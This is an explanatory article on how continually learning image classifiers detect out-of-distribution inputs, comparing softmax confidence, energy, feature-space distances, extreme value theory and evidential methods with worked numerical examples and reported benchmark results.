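# How continual learners recognise inputs unlike their training data: classifier criteria, reconstruction error and divergence measures

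## What counts as unlike the training data when a model keeps learning?

Continual learning trains one machine-learning model on data that arrive in stages, with little or no access to the data of earlier stages. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection recognises inputs that come from none of the distributions the model has learned so far. A system that keeps learning after its release needs both, because it receives inputs that nobody prepared for it and has to answer some, refuse others and keep a few for its next round of training. It usually sorts them with a criterion, which is a number computed from each input, and flags an input as OOD when that number passes a threshold.

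### Training in stages, and forgetting

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream, which is one whose data distribution changes over time. Learning incrementally means that new knowledge should add to the old instead of overwriting it. Most experiments divide the stream into tasks, usually groups of new classes. A popular toy version is Split MNIST, in which a network trains on five pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, one pair after another.

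Even on the same five pairs, what the network must do at the end can differ a good deal. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings by the mapping the network must learn. Here $X$ denotes the inputs, $C$ the tasks and $Y$ the labels within a task.

- In task-incremental learning, the user tells the network which pair an image belongs to, and the network chooses between two digits: $X \times C \to Y$.
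- In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change. The network says whether a digit is even or odd, without hearing which pair it came from: $X \to Y$.
- In class-incremental learning, the network must name any of the ten digits with no hint at all: $X \to C \times Y$.

The class-incremental setting is the hardest. When van de Ven and colleagues trained a plain network on the pairs of digits in sequence, its accuracy was 84% in the task-incremental setting, 60% in the domain-incremental one and 19.9% in the class-incremental one. A network that recognised only the last pair would score 20%. The same network reached 98.2% on all ten digits when it was trained on them together.

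This collapse is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new pair moves the network's parameters towards values that suit that pair, and the ordinary training objective does not keep them near the values that suited the old ones. A network that forgets tasks when trained on them in sequence can learn the same tasks when their examples alternate, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

Replay is based on alternation. It mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one, using either a small store of old data or imitations produced by a generative model. On Split MNIST, stored replay with 100 images per digit restored class-incremental accuracy to 88.8%, and generative replay restored it to 90.4%. A method that instead protects the parameters most important to old tasks reached 20.6%, so it gave hardly any protection against forgetting. Generative replay helped little on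 CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, where it reached 9.7%, against 7.7% with no protection and 37.6% with stored examples.

The problem of forgetting involves a kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In class-incremental learning, a model must infer which task an image belongs to and choose among the classes within that task. Van de Ven and colleagues connect task inference with OOD detection. For example, a 7 is an unfamiliar input to the part of the network that learned only 0 and 1.

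However, all these accuracies come from tests that contain only the ten digits. Such tests make the closed-world assumption that every test input comes from a distribution the model trained on. In *A wholistic view of continual learning with deep neural networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2023) criticise most continual-learning research for still relying on this assumption, although neural networks give overconfident false predictions on unknown and corrupted inputs. A learner can therefore score well on every digit and still classify an image of something else as a digit.

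### The parts a criterion can read

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a list of classes. In a neural network it has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a vector, and the space of these vectors is the feature space, where images of one class tend to lie near each other after training. A final layer then turns the vector into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts logits $z$ into probabilities:

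$$p_o = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The probabilities sum to one for any input, so a softmax classifier has no output for "none of these".

Unlike a classifier, an autoencoder is trained without class labels. Its encoder compresses the image into a short code, its decoder rebuilds the image from the code, and training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images, which is the reconstruction error. In *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, Mundt, Majumder and colleagues (2019) combine the two designs by attaching a decoder and a classifier to the same encoder. They also use the decoder to generate replay images. Such a model can supply confidence, distances in feature space and reconstruction error for the same input.

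### A letter, a blur, noise and next month's digit

Suppose a digit classifier has learned 0 to 7 and will learn 8 and 9 next month. Today it receives a letter A, a blurred 3, a square of random pixels and a clean 8. All four images differ from its training data, and each needs a different response.

A blurred image of a 3 should still be classified as "3", at least while a person could read it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this kind of change covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, $P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X)$, but the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The blurred digit is out-of-distribution under their definition, so flagging it may be statistically correct even when it is the wrong thing to do in practice. This changes with heavier blur, because at some point the image no longer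 supports any answer.

The digit reader should reject the letter. Tamang and colleagues use the term semantic shift for cases where $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, as when a classifier of dogs and cats receives a fox. The image need not look strange, since a fox may closely resemble a dog, and an A may resemble a carelessly written 4. It is up to the owner whether the digit reader should ever learn letters.

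A continual learner should also reject random pixels, but it should not store them for training. Mundt, Hong and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car, whose new data may contain both unfamiliar objects worth learning and the output of a failing sensor. If a detector flags both, the learner needs a separate way to decide which flagged inputs to keep.

The 8 is the case specific to continual learning. The digit reader has not learned 8s yet, so any digit it named would be wrong. It should reject the image today and store it if there is room, then learn it next month and accept it from then on. The same image becomes known because the model has changed. In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) describe the boundary between known and unknown inputs as a "moving target" because each task absorbs a region of the input space that used to count as unknown.

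### Two definitions of OOD

Researchers use two test designs to account for how the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs shifts as a model learns, and results from one may not apply to the other.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) treats future classes as OOD, so after task $t$ the classes learned so far count as known and all later ones as OOD. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the detector has to separate 10 known classes from 90 unknown ones after the first task, and 90 known from 10 unknown after the ninth. After the tenth, no unknown classes remain. The design fits the digit reader's 8 and 9, and it is demanding because future classes come from the same collection as the known ones and share their size, style and general look. Its weakness is that the test changes along with the model. If detection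 gets worse between the second task and the eighth, the detector may have deteriorated, or the remaining classes may be harder to tell from the known ones.

ElAraby and colleagues instead define OOD data as disjoint in meaning from *every* task in the sequence, including those still to come. For the digit reader, letters would qualify and the 8 would not. Because the OOD set stays fixed, one can test how well the model separates 0s and 1s from letters just after learning those digits, and again four tasks later. The difference is their measure of OOD forgetting. However, the test leaves out next month's digit, which is the kind of input an open-ended learner most needs to detect.

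A fixed set is the cleaner way to test whether a detector gets worse as the model keeps learning, but only the future-class design directly tests whether a learner will recognise its next class as new.

### Open set recognition

The formal statement of the problem predates most of this work and did not involve continual learning. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, started from a fault in ordinary classifiers. A linear classifier that uses a plane to separate dogs from birds and frogs labels everything on the dog side as a dog, however far it is from the dogs in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side is also labelled a dog.

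Their remedy is to charge the classifier for claiming territory where it has no data. Take one class, say the 3s, and let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognises a 3 and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space, the region far from known data, and $S_O$ a large ball that contains both the open space labelled "3" and all the training 3s. The open space risk is

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

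or, in words, the share of everything labelled "3" that lies far from any known 3. If the classifier labels ten units of volume as "3" and eight of them lie in open space, the risk is 0.8. If it shrinks its claim to four units, two of them in open space, the risk falls to 0.5.

A classifier could bring this risk close to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training images. So the full problem adds the ordinary error on training data, $R_E$, with a constant $\lambda_r$ that sets its weight:

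$$\arg\min_f \; \left\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E\big(f(\hat V \cup \hat K)\big) \right\}$$

Here $\hat V$ holds the training 3s and $\hat K$ the training examples of other known classes. A further set $U$ of unknown classes appears only in testing. Scheirer and colleagues describe their ratio as one of several theoretical possibilities. It is more useful for stating the goal than for achieving it, because it doesn't specify how to find the open space of a network with millions of possible inputs.

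Mundt, Majumder and colleagues restate the definition for continual learners. They define the known region as a union of balls around the training examples of all known classes, and call everything outside it open space. Their denominator covers only the balls, so the classifier with eight units outside and two inside would score $8/2 = 4$ instead of 0.8, and numbers from the two versions are not comparable. Their version does show how the boundary moves, because each task adds balls and so shrinks open space.

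Scheirer and colleagues also measure how open a problem is, as

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

where the target classes are those the model should identify. A reader that knows eight digits and faces all ten digits plus 26 letters has an openness of $1 - \sqrt{16/44}$, about 40%. After it learns 8 and 9 the figure is $1 - \sqrt{20/46}$, about 34%.

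Mundt, Majumder and colleagues reject adding an extra class for "anything else", because nobody has the unknown data in advance to train it on. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open world recognition, adds that refusing uncertain inputs is not enough either, since a model can be confident about an unknown input. Training on stand-in outliers may help, but the result depends on how well they resemble the inputs that actually arrive.

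### Where labels come in

A criterion may use labels to train the features, fit the detector or set the threshold, and it may use them for some of these steps but not others.

A criterion can depend on class labels through the features it uses or through its own calculation. Classifiers learn their features from labels, whereas plain autoencoders learn theirs without them. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from a class average relative to the spread of the data, needs labels to compute those averages. The distance to the nearest stored feature vectors can be calculated without labels, but if the vectors come from a classifier, labels have already influenced those distances. The same is true of reconstruction error when the model's encoder also serves a classifier. Comparing "supervised" and "unsupervised" criteria on such a model therefore compares only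 their formulas, and doesn't show how the criteria would perform if the model had been trained without labels.

Gupta and colleagues sort detectors differently, by whether knowledge of OOD inputs enters during training, in a calibration step afterwards, or only when the model runs. Detectors in the last group can still depend on labels. The highest softmax probability belongs there because it requires no fitting, but it depends entirely on a classifier trained with labels.

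The threshold can be set by running the criterion on known inputs held out from training and choosing the value that accepts a given share of them. This requires no class labels or OOD examples. Tuning the threshold on examples tagged "known" and "OOD" will often give better test results, but it uses information about the unknown that a deployed learner may not have. A continual learner may also no longer have its earlier data. Unless a small sample from each task is kept, the threshold will reflect only the latest task.

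### Measuring detection

Suppose a criterion gives higher scores to stranger inputs, and the digit reader's owner applies it to twenty known digits held back from training. Sixteen score below 0.45, three score between 0.50 and 0.60, and a badly written 7 scores 0.90. A threshold of 0.60 accepts nineteen of the twenty, which satisfies the rule "accept 95% of known validation data". Under this rule, roughly one in every twenty familiar inputs will raise a false alarm.

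Now four letters arrive and score 0.48, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The threshold catches three and lets one through. The false positive rate at 95% recall is therefore 1 in 4, or 25%. "Positive" here means "accepted as known", so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted, and lower is better. (A real test would use fresh known digits to check that the acceptance rate is still near 95%.)

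AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the criterion ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random known one, so random guessing gives 50%. Four letters and twenty digits make 80 pairs. The four letters score higher than 16, 19, 19 and 20 of the digits respectively. That is 74 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 92.5%.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though this will matter to users. If one image in a hundred is a letter and the rest are digits, then in 10,000 images the detector catches 75 of the 100 letters but wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 digits, so only about 13% of the images it flags are letters. Gupta and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier benchmark, which they consider unrealistic because it used known and OOD classes in equal proportion.

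A model's published AUROC can also stay the same while the model fails in use, a particular risk for a continual learner that keeps its threshold from an earlier task. Suppose training on the next task raises every score by 0.2. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 92.5%, as ElAraby and colleagues note for any order-preserving change applied to all scores alike. But the old threshold of 0.60 now rejects at least four of the twenty known digits, where it used to reject one.

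## What can a classifier trained on labels reveal about an unfamiliar input?

Supervised criteria reuse the feature vector and logits that a classifier already computes for every image, so most of them add almost no computation. Some use only the classifier's outputs and take low scores, or scores split between classes, as a sign of an OOD input. Others measure how far the feature vector lies from the classes the network has learned.

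### Highest probability and entropy

The simplest criterion is the highest softmax probability, $\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$, where $x$ is the image and $k$ runs over the known classes. An image counts as OOD if this probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this criterion as a baseline, but also showed that the probability can be high for an input that belongs to none of the classes. When a classifier of MNIST digits was given random Gaussian noise, its highest probability averaged 91%.

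But most real digits scored even higher, so the criterion could rank images even where its absolute values made no sense. It separated digits from Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 90%, from handwritten characters in the Omniglot dataset with 96%, and from printed letters with 85%.

Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p(y=k \mid x)\,\log p(y=k \mid x)$$

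The entropy of the classifier's output is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares, at about 2.30 nats for ten digits. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.) Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same highest probability, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. In practice, the choice between entropy and the highest probability seems to matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from an even distribution, which equals the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, and its results correlated highly with those of the highest probability.

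### Logits and energy

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by $e^3$, so no probability changes. The entropy doesn't change either, since it depends only on the probabilities. If a familiar image produces large logits and a strange one produces small logits with the same gaps, neither the probabilities nor the entropy can distinguish them.

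Two later proposals work with the logits directly. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, use the maximum logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, and treat low values as OOD. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy score:

$$E(x; f) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

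$K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is a temperature, which is 1 in the simplest version. Known images should have low energy, which means a large log-sum-exp (the logarithm of the summed exponentials). Four sets of logits for a three-class classifier show how the criteria differ.

| Logits | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991 | 0.057 | 6 | 6.01 |
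| (3, −2, −3) | 0.991 | 0.057 | 3 | 3.01 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | 0.693 | 10 | 10.69 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.367 | 3 | 3.09 |

The logits (6, 1, 0) and (3, −2, −3) differ by 3 in every entry, so they give the same highest probability and entropy. The maximum logit and the energy both rank the input with logits (3, −2, −3) as less familiar. These two criteria usually stay close, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

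The logits (10, 10, 0) could come from a photograph of a dog that belongs to one of two nearly identical breeds. The network responds equally strongly to both breeds, so the highest probability is only 0.5. The logits (3, 0, 0) could come from an object absent from the training data. Softmax confidence ranks this object as more familiar than the dog, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer logits for this reason when a classifier has hundreds of classes, many of them alike.

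Their results partly fit the explanation. For a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the gain was 0.14 points. But most of the improvement on Places365 came from artificial blobs (72% to 98%) and textures (65% to 79%). Photographs of scenes outside the known classes are the closest match to what a continual learner will meet in its next task. On these, the AUROC rose from 61% to 64%, and the false positive rate at 95% recall got slightly worse, from 88% to 89%.

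Liu and colleagues show exactly what softmax confidence loses. At $T=1$,

$$\log \max_k p(y=k \mid x) = E(x; f) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

For a familiar image, the energy tends to be low and the maximum logit high. The log of the highest softmax probability is the sum of the two, so much of the signal cancels. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number had highest softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

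On a CIFAR-10 classifier, scoring inputs by energy instead of the highest class probability cut the false positive rate at 95% recall from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Average AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on the texture and house-number datasets.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to raise the energy of images from a large outside collection, and the false positive rate dropped sharply, to 3.3%. This result depends on having suitable images to stand in for unfamiliar inputs.

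The theoretical case for energy is weaker than the experimental results. The argument is that training lowers the energy of known data, which makes energy a rough guide to how probable an input is. However, the ordinary training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't change if all of an image's logits rise or fall by the same amount. Training usually raises the correct logit and lowers the others, which would explain why familiar images tend to have low energy. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, and the general level of the logits can shift as the network learns further tasks.

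### Confidence far from the data

Softmax has no output for "none of these", so at best a classifier spreads probability evenly across the known classes when an input resembles none of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind, instead assign high probability to one class on such inputs.

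The theorem covers networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the number of regions is finite, multiplying almost any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the highest softmax probability approaches 100%. The only condition, a mild one, is that no two classes have the same slopes in that region.

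For example, suppose a classifier with two classes has logits of $2\alpha$ and $1.5\alpha$ in the outermost region. At $\alpha = 1$ the higher probability is 62%, at $\alpha = 10$ it is 99.3%, and at $\alpha = 20$ it is above 99.99%. Energy doesn't help here, because the log-sum-exp also grows with $\alpha$ and makes the input look more and more familiar. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only means that $\alpha$ has to be larger to reach the same probabilities.

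The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested images within the valid pixel range. They scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then projected the result back into that range. On each of four image datasets, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images.

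One training method is designed to reduce a classifier's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. It adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the variant that produces the highest confidence, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes for that variant. When a digit classifier trained this way was given noise, its highest class probability averaged 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes.

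Training on noise helped much less with handwritten letters. The average highest probability the classifier gave them fell from 82% to 75%, and the AUROC for separating digits from letters rose from 88.3% to 91.2%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on the different kinds of objects in CIFAR-100, the AUROC hardly changed (85.6% before, 85.2% after). Training on noise teaches a network to be unsure about noise, but a continual learner needs more help with new classes that resemble the old ones.

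### Uncertain inputs and unknown inputs

Better probability estimates alone would not let a classifier reliably identify unknown inputs. A digit classifier can be confident about an unknown input, such as an A that resembles a 4. Mundt, Majumder and colleagues add, following Boult and colleagues' survey of open world recognition, that an uncertain input need not be unknown. The classifier should be uncertain about a scrawl that could be a 3 or an 8, even though the scrawl is a known digit.

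A classifier's highest class probability can be as high on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones it misclassifies. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, it averaged 86% on misclassified digits and 92% on printed letters. A low value is therefore decent evidence that the classifier's answer is wrong, but weaker evidence about whether the image belongs to any known class.

A trained network has one set of weights, but many other sets would have fitted the training data about as well, and their predictions for an unfamiliar image might differ. Bayesian methods take these differences into account, and Monte Carlo dropout approximates them with little computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the predicted probabilities.

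Suppose half the runs give probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and the other half give (0.01, 0.99). Each run has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which reflects the disagreement. But if every run confidently reads the A as a 4, the average is as confident as the single network was.

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Mundt, Majumder and colleagues retrained their models with a dropout rate of 0.2 in every layer and ran each image through 50 times. Detection improved, especially for predictive entropy, but not enough to change which criteria performed best. They also object that Bayesian networks still make the closed-world assumption in training and evaluation. This seems right insofar as all the sampled networks must choose among the same known classes. Averaging helps when their predictions differ, but there is no general reason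 why an unknown input should make them differ.

### Measuring the lack of evidence

Evidential deep learning tries to build the distinction between uncertain and unknown into the output itself. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each of its $C$ classes. Adding one to each gives the parameters $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With $S = \sum_c \alpha_c$, the lack of evidence, or vacuity, is

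$$\mathrm{Vac} = \frac{C}{S}$$

A separate measure, dissonance, captures conflict. It uses each class's share of belief, $b_c = e_c / S$:

$$\mathrm{Diss} = \sum_c b_c \,\frac{\sum_{i \neq c} b_i \,\mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_c)}{\sum_{i \neq c} b_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_c) = 1 - \frac{|b_i - b_c|}{b_i + b_c}$$

The balance term is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 if either is zero. With three classes and no evidence, vacuity is 1 and dissonance is 0. With evidence of (10, 10, 0), vacuity is $3/23$, or 0.13, and dissonance is 0.87. Ideally, an ambiguous digit would produce conflicting evidence, as in the second case, and a letter would produce none.

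Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, brought the idea to class-incremental learning. Their network takes the exponential of each logit as the evidence for that class. The training loss has three parts:

- a term $\log S - \log \alpha_y$, which rewards evidence for the correct class $y$;
- a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, which from the second task on covers only the new classes;
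- a distillation term, also from the second task on, which keeps the outputs for old classes close to those of the previous version of the network.

The learner also replays 20 stored images per class. Aguilar and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten or five tasks. After each task, they tested whether vacuity could separate the classes learned so far from unseen ones, and compared it with criteria applied to a conventionally trained continual learner. The table gives averages over the tasks.

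| Criterion | AUROC, ten tasks | AUROC, five tasks | False positives at 95% recall, ten tasks | False positives at 95% recall, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 61.1% | 66.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Entropy | 61.7% | 66.7% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Energy | 60.9% | 65.0% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Vacuity | 64.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 76.1% |
| Dissonance | 55.7% | 57.0% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

Vacuity did best, and the evidential network was nearly as accurate as the conventional one, classifying 55.6% of images correctly after the last of five tasks, against 56.4%. But with a false positive rate of 76%, the detector still accepts about three in four images from classes it has never learned. Energy did slightly worse than the highest probability, so it did not have the advantage in this learner that Liu and colleagues found on a fixed CIFAR-10 network.

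The comparison between vacuity and energy is odd for another reason. Because the evidence is the exponential of the logit, $S$ equals $C$ plus the sum of the exponentials, and vacuity becomes

$$\mathrm{Vac} = \frac{C}{C + e^{-E(x; f)}}$$

with energy at $T=1$. For the logits (6, 1, 0) and (3, −2, −3), vacuity is 0.007 and 0.129. On any one network with a fixed number of classes, vacuity and energy rank all images in the same order. The rise in AUROC from 65.0% to 72.4% therefore can't come from the formula. It must come from how Aguilar and colleagues trained their network, or from the correction for differences between old and new classes that they apply to its logits. What the experiment supports is the evidential loss, as a way of training a network whose energy is more informative.

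Vacuity was also much better at recognising recent classes than older ones. In the five-task run, the false positive rate for separating the first task's classes from unseen ones was 52% just after the first task was learned. For classes from earlier tasks it was 86% to 91%, because their vacuity had drifted towards that of unseen classes. Dissonance tended to be higher for old classes than for unseen ones, because newer classes competed with them for evidence. A weighted mix of the two measures separated old classes from unseen ones somewhat better than vacuity alone, although Aguilar and colleagues found the best weight by trying several on test data.

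### Distance in feature space

The criteria so far all use the output of the final layer, and that layer discards information. If it turns 64 features into ten logits, the feature vector can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing any logit. An unfamiliar image may differ from the digits only in those directions, and then no function of the logits will reveal the difference.

Using distances also avoids, in principle, the tendency of ReLU networks to grow more confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks assign nearly equal probabilities to every class far from the stored training points, because their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from those points. The guarantee covers distances between inputs but not distances between the feature vectors of a ReLU network, which depend on features that may themselves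 behave strangely far from the data.

The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector $z$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$:

$$D(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A common version of the Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature and four for the second.

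A learner can store the means and the covariance without storing any images, which suits continual learning. But the formula assumes that each class forms a single, roughly elliptical cluster, and the stored statistics become outdated when later training changes the features.

OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, uses distances to adjust the logits. For each class, it averages the penultimate-layer activations of correctly recognised training images and records how far those images usually lie from the average. If a new image is abnormally far from the average of its predicted class, OpenMax lowers that class's score and adds the difference to an extra class for unknown inputs.

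A simplified version of OpenMax adjusts only the top class. If the logits are (6, 1, 0) and the distance has a 90% probability of being abnormal, the top logit falls from 6 to 0.6 and the unknown class receives the remaining 5.4. Softmax over all four scores then gives the unknown class about 98%. An image can therefore end up with almost no probability for any known class, which is impossible with ordinary softmax. Unlike a classifier with a trained "anything else" class, OpenMax needs no examples of unknown inputs.

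### Extreme distances in the latent space

A detector of this kind has to decide when a distance is abnormal. The decision should depend on how quickly large distances become rare among known images of the class, rather than on the average distance, which half of those images may exceed. Extreme value theory (EVT) deals with the tails of distributions, where these rare large distances lie.

Mundt, Majumder and colleagues applied the idea from OpenMax to the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder encodes each image as a small cloud of possible codes, and its training keeps these clouds close to a standard Gaussian. A classifier shares the encoder, so images of the same class cluster together.

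1. After a task, pass the available training images through the encoder, including replayed images of earlier classes, and keep those that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Average the codes of each class $c$ to get its mean, $\bar z_c$.
3. Measure the distance from each kept code to the mean of its own class. Mundt and colleagues use the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.
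4. For each class, fit a Weibull distribution to the tail of large distances. They set the size of the tail to 5% of the examples seen in that class. The fit yields a location $\tau_c$, a scale $\lambda_c$ and a shape $\kappa_c$.
5. For a new image with code $z$, compute the distance $d_c$ to every class mean, turn each distance into an outlier probability and take the smallest:

$$\omega(z) = \min_c \left[ 1 - \exp\left( -\left( \frac{|d_c - \tau_c|}{\lambda_c} \right)^{\kappa_c} \right) \right]$$

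6. Flag the image as unknown if $\omega(z)$ is above a rejection level $\Omega$.

(The 2019 paper prints the exponent $\kappa$ outside the exponential, which is not the Weibull form.)

For a class with $\tau = 0$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 2$, an image at distance 0.05 has an outlier probability of $1 - e^{-0.25}$, or 0.22. At distance 0.3 it is $1 - e^{-9}$, or 0.9999. A rejection level of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.17, so the detector would accept the first image and reject the second. Because the detector uses the lowest outlier probability across classes, an image only has to be close to one class to be accepted. If the 3s and 8s both have these parameters, an 8 at distance 0.3 from the 3s and 0.05 from the 8s still has an outlier probability of 0.22.

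The Weibull step accounts for some classes clustering more tightly than others. At a distance of 0.15, a compact class with $\lambda = 0.05$ gives an outlier probability of 0.9999, while a loose class with $\lambda = 0.2$ gives 0.43. For example, handwritten 1s vary less than handwritten 2s, so a deviation that is normal for a 2 could be suspicious for a 1. If all classes had the same parameters, with $\tau = 0$, the Weibull step would rank inputs the same way as distance to the nearest class mean.

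Keeping only correctly classified images prevents a misread 3 from stretching the boundary around the 3s, but it also leaves out unusual handwriting that the learner misreads, so similar handwriting may later be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. The cosine distance between two codes that point in the same direction is zero however much they differ in length, so the criterion ignores size in feature space much as softmax ignores the general level of the logits. Mundt and colleagues say only that cosine distance seemed sufficient in their experiments.

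EVT also works on the features of a plain classifier. In experiments by Mundt, Majumder and colleagues, it flagged unknown datasets more reliably when the encoder served both a classifier and a decoder. They suggest that a classifier may drop any feature that doesn't help separate the known classes, whereas an encoder that must also support reconstruction has to keep more information about the image. This is plausible, but the experiments compared whole models and so don't isolate this effect.

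### When nobody supplies the labels

All of these criteria need class labels, and a deployed learner may receive none. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (He and Zhu, 2022) gives the example of a food-recognition phone app whose users send photographs without labels. Earlier methods for learning from unlabelled streams assumed that every new image belonged to a new class, so they would treat another photograph of a familiar dish as a new food.

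He and Zhu's learner makes its own labels for the images of a new task. It passes the images through all but the last layer of the current network and groups the resulting feature vectors with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres. Each cluster becomes a new class. If the network already has 20 classes, images in the first new cluster get the label 21, those in the next get 22, and so on. The network trains on these pseudo-labels while replaying stored images of earlier classes and using distillation to stay close to its previous outputs.

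Before each new task, the detector has to separate test images of the classes learned so far from images of the coming task, using only the trained network's outputs. He and Zhu identify two problems that continual learning creates for the detector. The network is biased towards recently learned classes because it was trained on more of their data, and the measures against forgetting lower its confidence overall.

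Their criterion first corrects the bias by dividing each logit by the length of its class's weight vector in the final layer. It then applies softmax, finds the class with the highest probability $\hat s_{\max}$ and looks at the $M$ classes that arrived in the same task as that class. The score is

$$\mathrm{Conf} = \frac{\hat s_{\max}}{H + \epsilon}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat s_i \log_M \hat s_i$$

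where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The paper omits the minus sign, without which the ranking would be reversed.) High scores mean familiar. The reasoning is that a network that forgets how its tasks relate to one another can still tell the classes within each task apart, so a known image should produce a clear winner within its own task.

Suppose a classifier has learned two tasks of two classes each, and its highest probability for each of two images is 0.90, for the first class. It gives the other class in the same task 0.05 for the first image and 0.01 for the second, and in both cases the rest goes to the other task. The maximum probability can't distinguish these images, but He and Zhu's score is about 2.6 for the first and 4.4 for the second, where the gap between the two classes in the same task is larger.

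On CIFAR-100, they compared the criterion with three others: the highest probability, energy and ODIN, which softens the softmax with a high temperature and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The AUROC values below are averaged over the steps and over five runs.

| Criterion | 5 new classes per task | 10 new classes per task | 20 new classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 67.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
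| Energy | 70.7% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| ODIN | 72.3% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| He and Zhu's criterion | 75.4% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

With five new classes per task, removing either part of the method lowered the AUROC, to 71.2% without the bias correction and 70.8% without the entropy term. Even the full criterion accepted about 80% of new-class images as known at 95% recall, so an app that relied on it would mislabel most new dishes as dishes from its training data.

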